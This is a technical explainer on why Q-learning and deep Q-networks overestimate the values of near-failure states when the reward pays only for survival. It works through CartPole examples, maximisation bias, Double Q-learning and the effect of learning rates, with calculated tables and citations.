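# Overestimated values near failure when reinforcement learning pays only for survival

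## What is a state close to failure worth under a survival reward?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a numerical signal called the reward. Engineers use it to train walking robots, game-playing programs and the controllers of simulated cars. In many such tasks, the designer mainly wants the system to keep going, with the robot on its feet or the car on the road. The simplest reward for that purpose is a fixed amount for every step the system survives and nothing once it has failed.

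Many reinforcement learning methods estimate how much reward is still to come from each state. Errors in these estimates matter a good deal just before a failure, where one choice may decide whether the agent receives hundreds more rewards or none. An estimate that is too high there makes a dangerous state look tolerable. Judging whether an estimate is too high requires the correct value, which is easy to calculate when the reward is constant.

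### The pole on the cart

The usual small example is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. A controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Barto, Sutton and Anderson described the problem early in the field's history, and it is now available as CartPole in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's library of practice environments. According to the documentation page, *Cart Pole*, a *state* consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. There are two *actions*, a push of fixed force to the left and one to the right. After each push, the simulation advances one step and returns a new state and a reward. An *episode* is one attempt. It starts with all four numbers close to zero and ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees from the vertical or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track.

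The learner is the *agent*, and its rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), sets out the standard framework in full. In this framework, the state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. The pole's angle alone is not enough, because a pole leaning 11 degrees could be swinging back towards the vertical or outwards, and these lead to very different futures.

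The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of all future rewards. For a pole that never falls, a plain sum of equal rewards would be infinite, so the usual definition gives later rewards less weight. A reward k steps ahead is multiplied by γ^(k−1), where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward seventy steps ahead counts about half as much as an immediate one.

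A *Q-value* is the expected return after taking a given action in a given state and following some named policy from then on. Exact Q-values obey a consistency rule, the Bellman equation. For the best possible policy it reads

q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) ]

where r is the reward for the step, s′ the state that follows, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. In words: the worth of an action is the reward it brings at once plus the discounted worth of the best action in whatever state comes next, averaged over chance.

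An agent that does not know how the pole moves cannot solve this equation directly. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, approaches the solution from experience. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action and corrects it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the *target*, r + γ · max Q(s′, a′). The target includes the agent's own estimate for the next state, which is called *bootstrapping*. When a step ends in failure, there is no next state, so the target is the reward alone. *ReBound* (2026), a study of fast autonomous driving, applies this to collisions and shows in its equations that such an update estimates the discounted return cut off at the first crash.

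A short example shows how slowly a failure affects the estimates of earlier states. All estimates start at zero, and α is 0.5. In one state, the pole will stay up for one more step, earning the agent 1, and then fall on the next. On the first visit the target is 1 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the estimate moves from 0 to 0.5. On the second visit it moves to 0.75. The state before it should be worth 1.99, but each target depends on the next state's estimate, which may still be inaccurate. If the agent updates the earlier state when its successor's estimate is 0.5, the target is only 1.495.

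The estimates converge to the optimal values if every state-action pair has its own table entry, each pair is visited infinitely often, and the learning rate shrinks in the right way. Errors therefore occur when learning is unfinished or one of these conditions is broken. One source of upward error is the maximum in the formula, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the largest true value (the *maximisation bias*).

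### Counting the steps that remain

A *survival reward* is a constant positive reward for each step the agent keeps operating, with nothing after failure. The examples below assume a reward of 1 for each survived step, 0 for the failing step, and a discount factor γ of 0.99. Their numbers are calculated from these assumptions, not measured. Sutton and Barto use the same rewards in their version of the pole problem, with +1 for each step without a failure.

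In a task that never ends, adding the same constant to every reward raises the value of every state equally, so preferences between states don't change. Sutton and Barto set the proof as an exercise. When episodes can end, a constant reward favors longer episodes, but it doesn't show how close the agent is to failure. A step with the pole at one degree gives the same reward as a step with it at eleven degrees. The agent can learn the difference in danger only from the transition where the rewards stop, and that information has to pass backwards through the value estimates, one state after another.

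Now suppose that failure is certain whatever the agent does, and that k survived steps remain before it. Call the value of that state V(k). With no survived steps left, V(0) = 0. One step earlier the agent collects 1 and then nothing, so V(1) = 1. One step earlier again, V(2) = 1 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. In general V(k) = 1 + γ · V(k−1), and the terms add up to a geometric series:

V(k) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1) = (1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

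If failure never comes, γ^k shrinks to nothing and the value is 1/(1 − γ), or 100.

| Survived steps left (k) | Value when the failing step pays 0 | Value when the failing step also pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.99 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 40.1 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 63.8 |
| 500 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| failure never comes | 100 | 100 |

The formula can also be read as a probability. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots that have to reach a goal without falling or crashing. It defines the *survival mass* of a state and action as the chance that a randomly chosen future moment comes before failure, with nearer moments more likely to be chosen in proportion to the discount. With k steps left on a recorded path, the survival mass is 1 − γ^k. The value under a survival reward is the survival mass divided by (1 − γ), so when γ = 0.99,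 a state worth 9.6 has a survival mass of 9.6 per cent.

Among doomed states, value changes little from one to the next, because one more step of survival adds γ^k, which is never more than 1. Value drops steeply between the last state from which the agent can still save the pole and the first from which it cannot. Suppose that a perfect controller could hold the pole up forever from that last recoverable state. The correct push earns 1 and leads to a state worth 100, so its Q-value is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. The wrong push also earns 1 but leads to a state with nine steps of survival left, so its Q-value is 9.6. The two pushes have the same immediate reward, but their Q-values differ by about 90 points on a scale of 100. When the pole is upright, both pushes leave it recoverable, so both are worth 100.

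The states on either side of that drop can be nearly identical, with the same angle and slightly different angular velocities. The four numbers alone don't show where the boundary is, because it depends on the mechanics of the pole and the strength of the motor. The agent can locate it only by falling or by learning from recorded falls.

Moazami and Doerschuk (2020), in *Modeling Survival in model-based Reinforcement Learning*, based a method on the observation that most choices in survival tasks hardly matter. Their example is Pong, where an agent that has just returned the ball can do anything while the ball crosses the field and comes back. They therefore drop the usual estimate of reward and train a model of danger on the last stretch before each failure. In an episode that fails at time T, the state at time t gets a danger score of γ^(T−t). Apart from a shift of one step, this score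 is 1 minus the survival mass, so a state with danger near 1 has a value near 0.

A *near-failure state* is one from which failure within a few steps is likely or certain. If failure is only likely, the state's value can still be high. Suppose the best available action saves the pole for good with probability p and otherwise lets it fall at once. The state is then worth 100p. A one-in-ten chance of rescue is worth 10, slightly more than ten guaranteed steps followed by a certain fall, and an even chance is worth 50. A high value estimate for a near-failure state can therefore be correct, depending on the actual chance of rescue.

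### The step on which the pole falls

CartPole does not follow the convention above. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the agent by default receives +1 for every step taken, "including the termination step", so a step that ends in a fall earns the same reward as any other.

Paying for the last step makes a doomed state with k survived steps left worth V(k+1) instead of V(k), as the last column of the table shows. The difference is γ^k, which is a full point for a pole that falls on the next step, 0.9 with ten steps left, and practically nothing for a safe state. The order of the states and the best policy do not change. However, someone who trains an agent on default CartPole and checks its estimates against a formula with an unpaid last step will find an apparent overestimation of up to one point, largest immediately before the fall, even if the agent has learned its task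 perfectly.

More generally, if the failing step gives a reward f, a doomed state followed by k survived steps is worth V(k) + γ^k · f. Default CartPole has f = 1. Moazami and Doerschuk describe the same task with a negative reward on the transition into failure, which makes the values of doomed states negative when failure is close enough. Surviving longer is worth more as long as f is below 100, the value of never failing.

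CartPole also offers an option named after Sutton and Barto, which gives 0 for every ordinary step and −1 for the failing one. A state from which the agent survives k more steps then has the value −γ^k, and V(k) equals 100 times this value plus 100. The two schemes rank all states and actions identically, but values range from 0 to 100 under the survival reward and from −1 to 0 under the penalty. An error of one point on the survival scale therefore corresponds to an error of 0.01 on the penalty scale, so error sizes from studies with different rewards can be compared only after they are converted to the same scale.

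Gymnasium's other version of the task, which runs the cart and pole in the physics simulator MuJoCo, no longer pays for the failing step. The change log in Farama Foundation's *Inverted Pendulum* lists the old payment as a bug, and from version 5 on, the agent gets +1 only while the pole is upright. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, which announced the release, credits the correction with faster learning but gives no figures. The claim is plausible because paying for a fall makes the only signal of failure slightly less clear, though the payment changes a state's value by at most one point in a hundred. The correct value of a state from which failure is unavoidable therefore differs between Gymnasium's two versions.

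CartPole episodes can also stop after 500 steps without the pole falling. *Termination* is an end that is part of the task, such as the pole's fall. No reward follows it, so the target is the last reward alone. *Truncation* is a stop imposed from outside, such as the 500-step limit. The task would otherwise have continued, so the target should still include the discounted value of the last state, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* and *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo et al., 2018) both advise.

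### Too high compared with what?

Even when the rewards are fixed, a state can have several correct values, because the return depends on what the agent does next. For example, suppose an agent on a narrow beam has two actions at every step. One keeps it on the beam and earns 1, while the other makes it fall immediately and earns nothing.

Sutton and Barto define the *optimal value* of a state as the largest expected return that any policy achieves from it. On the beam, the best policy always picks the right action, never falls and collects 100. Q-learning estimates the optimal value, whatever the agent does while it learns.

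The *value of the policy actually followed* can be far lower than the optimal value. A learning agent usually explores. It mostly follows its *greedy policy*, which takes the action with the highest current estimate, but sometimes acts at random. Its *behaviour policy* includes these random moves. Suppose the agent on the beam has learned the right action but chooses at random on one step in ten. Half of those random choices are wrong, so it falls with probability 0.05 on each step. Its value v satisfies v = 0.95 × (1 + 0.99v), which gives about 16. An estimate of 100 is therefore correct as an optimal value but more than six times too high as a forecast of what the agent will earn while it keeps exploring.

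The *return later observed* is what the agent collects in one episode, and it varies widely around the value of the policy. The exploring agent survives fewer than ten further steps in about 40 per cent of attempts, for a return below 9.6, and fifty or more in about 8 per cent, for a return of at least 39.5. A single low return is therefore weak evidence against an estimate of 16. Averaging over many episodes gives strong evidence, but only about the policy that produced them.

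A state should count as near failure because of its prospects at that moment, and a fall on the next step is not enough to show that. Collecting the step just before each fall therefore biases the observed returns. On the beam, every step presents the same state, so the step before a fall differs from the others only in what happened next. Its observed return is always 1, while the state's true value is 16 under the policy and its optimal value is 100. The gap comes entirely from selecting steps by their outcome.

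From here on, *true value* means the optimal value, and *overestimation* means a learned value above it, unless the text names another policy. No policy earns more on average than the optimal one, so an estimate above the optimal value is too high for every policy. This standard is demanding because an estimate can exceed what the agent currently earns and still be below what it could earn. Not every published result meets it or aims to. Li and colleagues, for instance, derive an overestimation relative to the behaviour that produced their recorded episodes, which does not by itself show that the estimate exceeds the optimal value.

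## When does tabular Q-learning overvalue states near failure?

Tabular Q-learning stores a separate estimate for every state-action pair, so correcting one doesn't change the others. In one common setting, the estimates can never exceed the optimal values during learning, even near failure.

### Deterministic steps and zero starting values

Tabular Q-learning never overestimates a value if an action taken in a given state always has the same result, no reward is negative, and every estimate starts at zero. The proof is by induction. No estimate is too high at the start, and an update cannot make one too high if none was too high before it.

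At the start every estimate is zero, and a sum of non-negative rewards cannot be less than zero, so the claim holds. Now take any later update and assume that the claim held just before it. No estimate for the next state exceeds its optimal value, so the largest of them does not exceed the largest optimal value:

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ≤ r + γ · max q(s′, a′) = q(s, a)

The equality on the right is the Bellman equation, which needs no average over next states here because only one is possible. If the step ends in failure, the target is the reward alone, which equals q(s, a). In both cases the target is no higher than the optimal value. The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and the target, so it cannot be higher either.

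The argument holds for any learning rate between 0 and 1, any order of visits and any amount of exploration. Taking the maximum does not cause overvaluation, because all the errors are underestimates. Lecture slides from the University of Auckland give the same bounds for the version in which each target replaces the old estimate, and also state that the estimates never decrease during training.

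For example, an agent with a learning rate of 0.5 passes in order through five states with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 survived steps left. On the first run, every successor's estimate is still zero, so the first four estimates all move to 0.5. From the second run on, the targets also include the successors' learned values.

| Survived steps left | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 10 runs | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
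| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.99 | 3.71 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.49 | 1.92 | 2.90 | 2.97 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.37 | 1.62 | 1.98 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every estimate approaches its true value from below. The estimates also meet the stricter standard in *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), which counts an estimate as too high when it exceeds the value of the current greedy policy. That value may be well below the optimum. In the deterministic case, the estimates never decrease, so each one is an average of zero and earlier targets that were no higher than its current target. Each estimate is therefore at most its current target. Applying this bound at each step along the greedy path shows that no estimate exceeds the greedy policy's value.

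Near-failure states can still look too good relative to safe ones, because Q-learning learns small values faster than large ones. With the same learning rate, a perfectly safe state that leads back to itself has an estimate of only 39 after 100 updates, although it is worth 100. By then, the estimate for a doomed state worth 4 has long since reached 4, so the estimated gap between the two states is 35, while the true gap is 96.

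The proof does not apply to tabular Q-learning on CartPole because outcomes can look random from the table's entries alone, even though the simulated pole obeys fixed mechanics. CartPole's state consists of four continuous numbers, so using a table requires dividing each number's range into cells. The same push from the same cell can then lead to different cells, one recoverable and one not.

### High starting values and the falls needed to correct them

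Designers sometimes deliberately start all estimates high so that the agent tries untested actions. Under the survival reward, the highest possible value is 100. When the agent survives a step and reaches a state estimated at 100, the update target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so estimates that start at 100 begin to drop only after the agent falls.

In the five-state chain with every estimate at 100, the first run changes only the last state's estimate, which drops to 50. The second run lowers the estimate for the state before it to 75.25. The estimate for the state with four survived steps left stays at 100 until the fifth fall, although its true value is 3.94. With a learning rate of 0.1, the last state alone needs 22 falls before its estimate drops below 10. If that state has two actions and both are fatal, it needs 44 falls, because the agent must try each action 22 times. A table of zeros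 also starts optimistic when the reward is −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, because zero is then the highest possible value.

An error's sign can affect how quickly it fades. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate upper bounds for overestimation and underestimation errors. The bound for underestimation shrinks at least as fast as the bound for overestimation, and sometimes faster. This difference arises because Q-learning's targets use the highest estimate among the next state's actions. An underestimate is ignored when another action has a higher estimate, while an overestimate can be selected and carried into the targets of other entries.

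Lee's worked example has one state and two actions that both lead back to it, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no rewards, so the true values are zero. One action gets 90 per cent of the updates and its estimate starts at −20. The other gets 10 per cent and its estimate starts at +1. The high estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.01α per step, because it is rarely updated and its target is nine tenths of its current value. At α = 0.05, it takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve, while a bound on the low estimate halves about every 15 steps.

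Lee calls the result "not a universal positive-bias theorem" because it compares limits on the errors and doesn't establish their average sign. In the example, the high estimate persists because it is used to compute its own target. The target for a fatal step contains no estimate, so each fall corrects that step's value directly. Correction near failure is still delayed because it takes repeated falls, and further runs to pass the correction back to earlier states.

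### Chance and the larger of two averages

The equality in the proof does not hold when an action's outcome is random, because the optimal value averages over good and bad outcomes, while each target reflects only the one that occurred. A lucky outcome therefore gives a target above the average.

Suppose a state has two actions, and each is equally likely to lead to a safe state worth 100, giving a target of 100, or to an immediate fall, giving a target of 0. The true value of both actions is 50. The agent tries each action four times and averages the targets, as Q-learning does when the learning rate is 1 on the first try of an action, 1/2 on the second, 1/3 on the third and so on.

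Either average is correct in expectation. But the target for an earlier state uses the larger of the two:

| Larger of the two averages | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 25 | 9.4% |
| 50 | 37.5% |
| 75 | 40.6% |
| 100 | 12.1% |

The estimated value of the state averages 63.7, almost 14 points above its true value. The estimate is too high in 53 per cent of cases and too low in 10 per cent. In 12 per cent of cases, the agent has survived all four trials of at least one action, so that action looks perfectly safe.

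The bias shrinks with more experience. It falls to about 7 points with 16 samples of each action, and to just under 3 with 100. But half of these trials end in a fall, so reducing the bias to 3 points takes about a hundred falls from this state. An agent that learns to avoid the state stops collecting samples long before that, and its estimate at that point stays in the table.

With a constant learning rate, the bias never disappears. At α = 0.5, each new outcome counts for half of the estimate, the one before it for a quarter, and so on. If each outcome is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the long-run estimate is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, and the larger of two such estimates averages 66.7.

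This matches a formula more than thirty years old. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens to the target when the estimates carry random errors that average zero. They assumed independent errors, spread evenly between −ε and +ε, and n actions with the same true value. The target is then too high by an average of

γ · ε · (n − 1) / (n + 1)

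With ε = 50 and two actions, the larger estimate is 16.7 points too high, and the discount reduces this error to 16.5 in the earlier state's target. Thrun and Schwartz were considering errors from neural networks and similar approximators, but the formula applies whatever the source of the noise.

The formula gives the worst case because it assumes the actions are tied, so noise alone determines which one has the highest estimate. If the best action is better than the others by more than the noise can reverse, the bias disappears. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected large errors in navigation, where several moves are often about equally good, and small errors in games with few good moves.

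They also worked out when such errors would ruin a policy. Their tasks give a reward of 1 on reaching a goal and nothing before, so correct values rise along the path to the goal. With n actions and errors of up to ε, the full error added at each step is c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). If every step adds this much, a state further from the goal can look better than a nearer one once the discount factor γ exceeds 1/(1 + c). For five actions and errors of up to 0.1, that threshold is 0.9375. In their tests, a simulated robot with five moves had to reach a goal, with a penalty of 1 for collisions. Learning failed completely at γ = 0.98, even with the approximator that worked best overall. With one of the weaker approximators, learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no true value could be above 1. The formula for a single target also applies to survival rewards, but the thresholds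 apply only to tasks with a goal.

Overestimation doesn't require evenly spread noise either. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) prove a lower limit on the overestimate that holds for errors from any source, independent or not. If m actions share the same true value, their errors sum to zero and the mean squared error is C, then the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). In the example above, if the agent survives three times out of four with one action and once out of four with the other, the averages are 75 and 25. The errors are +25 and −25, so C is 625 and the lower limit is 25, exactly the amount by which the larger average is too high.

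Van Hasselt and his co-authors distinguish this bias from the effect of deliberately high starting values, which favour actions the agent has not tried. The bias arises because Q-learning takes the maximum of its estimated action values, which favours actions that the agent has tried and that happened to turn out well. This makes the overestimate harder to recognise as an error.

### Why the bias gathers near failure

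Under a survival reward, almost all the noise in the targets comes from the discounted value of the next state, which differs by up to 99 between a survived step and a fall. The reward differs by only one point. Targets are therefore very noisy in states where the agent might fall. In a safe state, the target is about 100 every time.

The next table repeats the two-action example with other chances of survival, again with four samples of each action.

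| Chance of survival | True value | Average of the larger estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 10 | 17.0 | 7.0 |
| 50% | 50 | 63.7 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 90 | 97.0 | 7.0 |
| 99% | 99 | 100.0 | 1.0 |

The bias is largest where the outcome is most uncertain, and it disappears where survival or failure is certain. If a fall is certain after exactly ten more steps, the state's targets have no noise, so maximisation bias cannot inflate its value. Relative to the true value, however, the error is largest where survival is unlikely. A state with a true value of 10 is overestimated by 70 per cent, and one with a true value of 1 by about 100 per cent.

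Safe states are also protected by an upper limit on the estimates. If all estimates start between 0 and 100, every target lies in that range, and so does every later estimate. A state that is truly worth 100 therefore cannot be overestimated. The further a state's true value is below 100, the more it can be overestimated.

Noise causes the most overestimation when the actions' true values are close. At the last state from which a pole can be recovered, the two pushes differ so much in value that moderate errors cannot change which one looks better. When the pole is upright, the two pushes have equal value, but neither has any noise. Noise and similar values occur together in states where several actions all offer a similar, uncertain chance of recovery.

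Bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose an earlier state has only one action, which the agent always survives and which leads to the two-action state. The earlier state's true value is 1 + 0.99 × 50 = 50.5, but its average target is 1 + 0.99 × 63.7 = 64.1. Discounting shrinks the error by only 1% per step, so 12.4 of the original 13.7 points remain ten steps back along a path without choices.

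An overestimate spreads no further back if the earlier state also offers a safe action correctly estimated at 100. The maximum is then 100 whatever the risky action's estimate, so the state's own value is correct. The risky action's estimate is still too high, and in the 12 per cent of cases where one of the two actions available after it looks perfectly safe, the risky action ties with the truly safe one.

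A moderately good alternative only partly protects against overestimation. If the alternative is worth 60 and correctly estimated, the state should also be worth 60, but its estimate averages 71.0 because chance pushes the risky action's estimate above 60 more than half the time. With an alternative worth 80, the average is 82.4. The error therefore spreads furthest through regions where every action is dangerous.

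As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, overestimation does harm when the errors differ between states. Survival rewards produce such errors because the values of safe states are already at the maximum, while those of uncertain states are far below it, leaving room to overestimate them.

### Using a second table

The standard remedy, Double Q-learning, separates choosing an action from judging it. Van Hasselt proposed it in 2010. The agent keeps two tables, A and B, and each experience updates only one of them, picked at random. To update A, the agent finds the action with the highest estimate in A but takes that action's value from B:

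target = r + γ · Q_B(s′, the best action according to Q_A)

The roles switch when B is updated. In the two-action example, an action may look good in A because of lucky trials, but B uses different trials, so its estimate for the chosen action averages 50, which is correct.

When one action is safer than the other, using one table to choose an action and another to evaluate it makes the estimate too low. Suppose the agent survives 90 per cent of the time with one action and 50 per cent with the other, and each table gets two of the four samples per action. If ties are settled at random, table A picks the worse action in 20 per cent of cases. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82, while the state is worth 90. Ordinary Q-learning, with all four samples per action in one table, averages 91.0, so the remedy replaces an error of +1 with one of −8. It helps most when the actions are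 about equally risky, and it can do more harm than good when one is clearly safer but the agent has little data.

Low estimates can also persist. In *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning*, Ren, Zhu and colleagues (2021) analyse a task with two states and a discount factor of 0.99. In the first state, every action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, so the state's value is 100. In the second, the agent can move to the first state for a reward of 1, or stay for a slightly larger reward, which is worth 110 in the long run. With errors of up to 1 in either direction, Double Q-learning has three fixed points for the second state's value: the correct 110, and two false ones at about 100.2 and 101.2. At the lowest, the agent picks the better action only 62 per cent of the time. Ren and colleagues also prove that none of these fixed points can exceed the true optimum.

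Small differences in danger create a comparable problem under survival rewards. An action with a one-in-a-thousand risk of falling lowers the value by only 0.1 points if the agent takes it once and is safe afterwards. If the agent takes it at every step, the value falls from 100 to 90.9, roughly the same proportion as the gap in Ren and colleagues' example. Errors of one point can easily hide the 0.1-point difference at a single step.

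In practice, Double Q-learning's estimates do not always end up too low. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) reruns a demonstration from Sutton and Barto's textbook in which noise makes a losing route look profitable. With the exploration used there, even an agent that had learned the right choice would take the losing route 5 per cent of the time. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated substantially. Double Q-learning came much closer to 5 per cent but stayed slightly above it even after its estimates had settled.

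Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, try to tune the balance between the two errors. Their method picks the K actions with the highest estimates in one table, then uses the other table's highest estimate among those actions. With K = 1, this is Double Q-learning. When K covers all actions, both tables make ordinary Q-learning updates, each using the other's maximum.

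Their tabular test has a single state that never ends and rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value is 0. They averaged 1,000 runs with a discount factor of 0.95:

| Actions | Q-learning | Double Q-learning | Best setting of K reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | +32.84 | −40.23 | −2.35 (K = 4) |
| 80 | +39.60 | −53.48 | −0.62 (K = 6) |

One passage of the paper gives the true value as 20, which contradicts the set-up. The improvement is large, but the best K depends on the number of actions, and choosing it requires knowing the true value or testing several settings. K must also be a whole number, and with 40 actions, raising it from 4 to 5 changes the error from −2.35 to +3.93. CartPole has only two actions, so K can only be 1 or 2, which correspond to the two methods that the new method was meant to improve on.

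The errors in this test are also larger than a single dangerous step would produce. Every action returns to the same state, so each new target includes the inflated estimate again and the bias builds up. A near-failure state usually leads to either safety or a fall, so the error enters only once. A long dangerous stretch lies between these cases, because each uncertain state along it can add its own bias.

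### Learning rate, discount factor and a gentler maximum

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, kept the maximum and varied other settings. Their first task is a grid of nine squares with a goal that gives a reward of 5. Every step before the goal gives a reward of either −12 or +10 at random, an average of −1. They compared the learned value of the starting square with its correct value, which is 0.36 at a discount factor of 0.95.

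| Method | Error at the starting square |
|---|---|
| Q-learning with a decaying learning rate | +14.43 |
| Double Q-learning | −7.22 |
| Q-learning with a fixed learning rate of 0.05 | +0.095 |
| Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.6 | +1.25 |
| Q-learning with averaged rewards | −1.42 |

A small fixed learning rate averages over many outcomes, which reduces the noise that biases the maximum upward. In the two-action survival example, the long-run bias is 16.7 points at a learning rate of 0.5, about 6.5 at 0.1 and about 4.5 at 0.05. But a small rate also corrects errors slowly, which matters if the starting values are high. *An Investigation Into the Effect of the Learning Rate on Overestimation Bias* (Chen, Schomaker and Wiering, 2021) also found overestimation at high rates but not at low ones when a neural network learned mazes, although a decaying rate helped in that setting.

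Whether decay helps depends partly on its speed. A learning rate of 1/n is ideal for the last uncertain decision, where all targets come from the same distribution. For earlier decisions, the targets improve as learning proceeds, but a 1/n rate gives outdated targets as much weight as new ones. That may be why the fixed rate did so much better on the grid.

Averaging the rewards would help little under a survival reward, since almost all the noise is in the value of the next state. Lowering the discount factor leaves less room for overestimation, but it does so by giving states a few steps from failure nearly the same value as safe ones. At γ = 0.6, the highest possible value is 2.5, and a state with five survived steps left before certain failure is worth 2.3, or 92 per cent of that maximum. At γ = 0.99, the same state is worth 4.9 per cent of the maximum.

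Wagenbach and Sabatelli also tested CartPole with a neural network instead of a table. With γ = 0.999 and episodes of at most 200 steps, they give the correct starting value as about 181, and the network overestimated it by 1,459. With γ = 0.97, they give the correct value as about 34, and the network overestimated it by 3.47. The agent performed just as well. The mechanisms described so far can't explain an error as large as the one at γ = 0.999. Even a pole that never fell would be worth only 1,000 at that γ, and a table whose values started below 1,000 could not exceed it.

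Randomness doesn't always produce a large bias. In blackjack, where both the cards and the rewards are random, tabular Q-learning overestimated the correct average of −0.045 by only 0.008. With the fixed learning rate, the overestimate was slightly larger, at 0.026. Double Q-learning underestimated the average by 0.080.

Another approach weakens the maximum as learning proceeds. In *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the usual Q-learning target with the SARSA target, which averages the next state's estimates, weighted by how often the current policy would choose each action. They used a small tabular problem with two terminal states and a discount factor of 0.9, and added zero-mean random noise to the estimates before computing each target.

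With Q-learning targets, the estimates rose quickly but settled above the optimal values. SARSA targets were slower and barely affected by the noise. A mixture that began as pure Q-learning and shifted steadily to SARSA was fast and less biased. On ten simulated movement tasks, a version of this idea used with neural networks raised the average score of one widely used algorithm from 658 to 746 and of another from 493 to 740. Those scores measure overall performance, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better values near failure.

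Averaging over the policy's actions, as the SARSA target does, protects against overestimation only if the policy did not choose those actions because of noise in their values. This held for Omura and colleagues because they drew fresh noise for each target. In a table, however, if a lucky run of survivals is already stored and the agent acts greedily on it, the average over its policy equals the maximum and the bias returns. The SARSA target also estimates the value of the current policy, which late in training can be far below the optimal value if the agent still explores.

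When outcomes are random, Q-learning can overestimate values even if its estimates start at zero, and this can slow learning considerably. In *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) construct a problem with four states and two actions on which Q-learning, started from zero, needs a number of updates proportional to 1/(1 − γ)⁴ to reach a given accuracy. With only one action, there is no maximum to take, and a number proportional to 1/(1 − γ)³ is enough. They attribute the difference to overestimation. At γ = 0.99 it is a factor of 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. The result describes the worst case and assumes that every state-action pair is updated in every round, whereas an agent that has to fall to learn about falling updates them less evenly.

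## What do neural networks and replayed experience add to the error?

A CartPole state consists of four continuous numbers, so a table cannot have an entry for every state, and most current methods use a neural network instead. The network takes a state as input and uses a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, to compute an estimate for each action. Training changes the weights so that the estimate for a recorded step moves closer to that step's target. The best-known method of this kind, the deep Q-network (DQN), uses the same target as tabular Q-learning.

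A neural network computes all its value estimates from the same weights, so correcting one estimate changes others. This helps an agent that never meets exactly the same state twice. Near failure, though, it lets the high values of safe states spread to doomed ones, and estimates can drift once the agent stops falling.

### A smooth curve across a steep drop

In the pole example, value drops from 100 in the last recoverable state to about 9 in the first doomed one. A standard network cannot reproduce this jump exactly because its layers compute weighted sums and pass them through continuous functions. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) points out that the result is always continuous, and adds that discontinuous *critics* (networks that estimate values) are uncommon in practice. A continuous curve can still be very steep, so the size of the error depends on how closely training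 fits the drop.

Suppose the states lie on a line. On one side of a boundary the agent can keep going forever, so every state is worth 100. On the other side failure is certain, and the agent survives nine more steps from the first state, eight from the next, and so on. As a crude stand-in for a network, we estimate each state's value by averaging the true values of that state and its two nearest neighbours on each side, with more weight on states that occur more often in the training data. The last three columns show the estimates when each safe state occurs as often as each doomed one, 10 times as often and 100 times as often.

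| State | True value | Equally often | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, second from the boundary | 100 | 81.7 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| Safe, next to the boundary | 100 | 63.3 | 94.3 | 99.4 |
| Doomed, 9 steps left | 8.6 | 44.6 | 88.0 | 98.6 |
| Doomed, 8 steps left | 7.7 | 25.8 | 73.5 | 96.4 |
| Doomed, 7 steps left | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

When safe and doomed states are equally common in the data, the estimate for the first doomed state is 36 points too high and the estimate for the safe state next to it is 37 points too low. These errors almost cancel, so smoothing has no upward bias of its own. Unequal data creates the bias. When safe states are 100 times as common, their estimates are nearly correct, but the estimate for the first doomed state is 90 points too high.

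In the last recoverable state, the correct push leads to the second safe state and the wrong push leads to the first doomed one. The true Q-values of the two pushes differ by about 90 points. If the agent computes them from the estimates in the table, the difference shrinks to 37 points with equal data, 10 in the next column and 1 in the last. The correct push still ranks first, but a small further error, such as maximisation bias, can reverse the order.

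Bootstrapping then uses the smoothed estimates as targets. With equal data, the next target for the doomed state with nine steps left is 1 + 0.99 × 25.8 = 26.5, about three times its true value. The safe state next to the boundary gets a target of 81.9 instead of 100, so the underestimate spreads as well.

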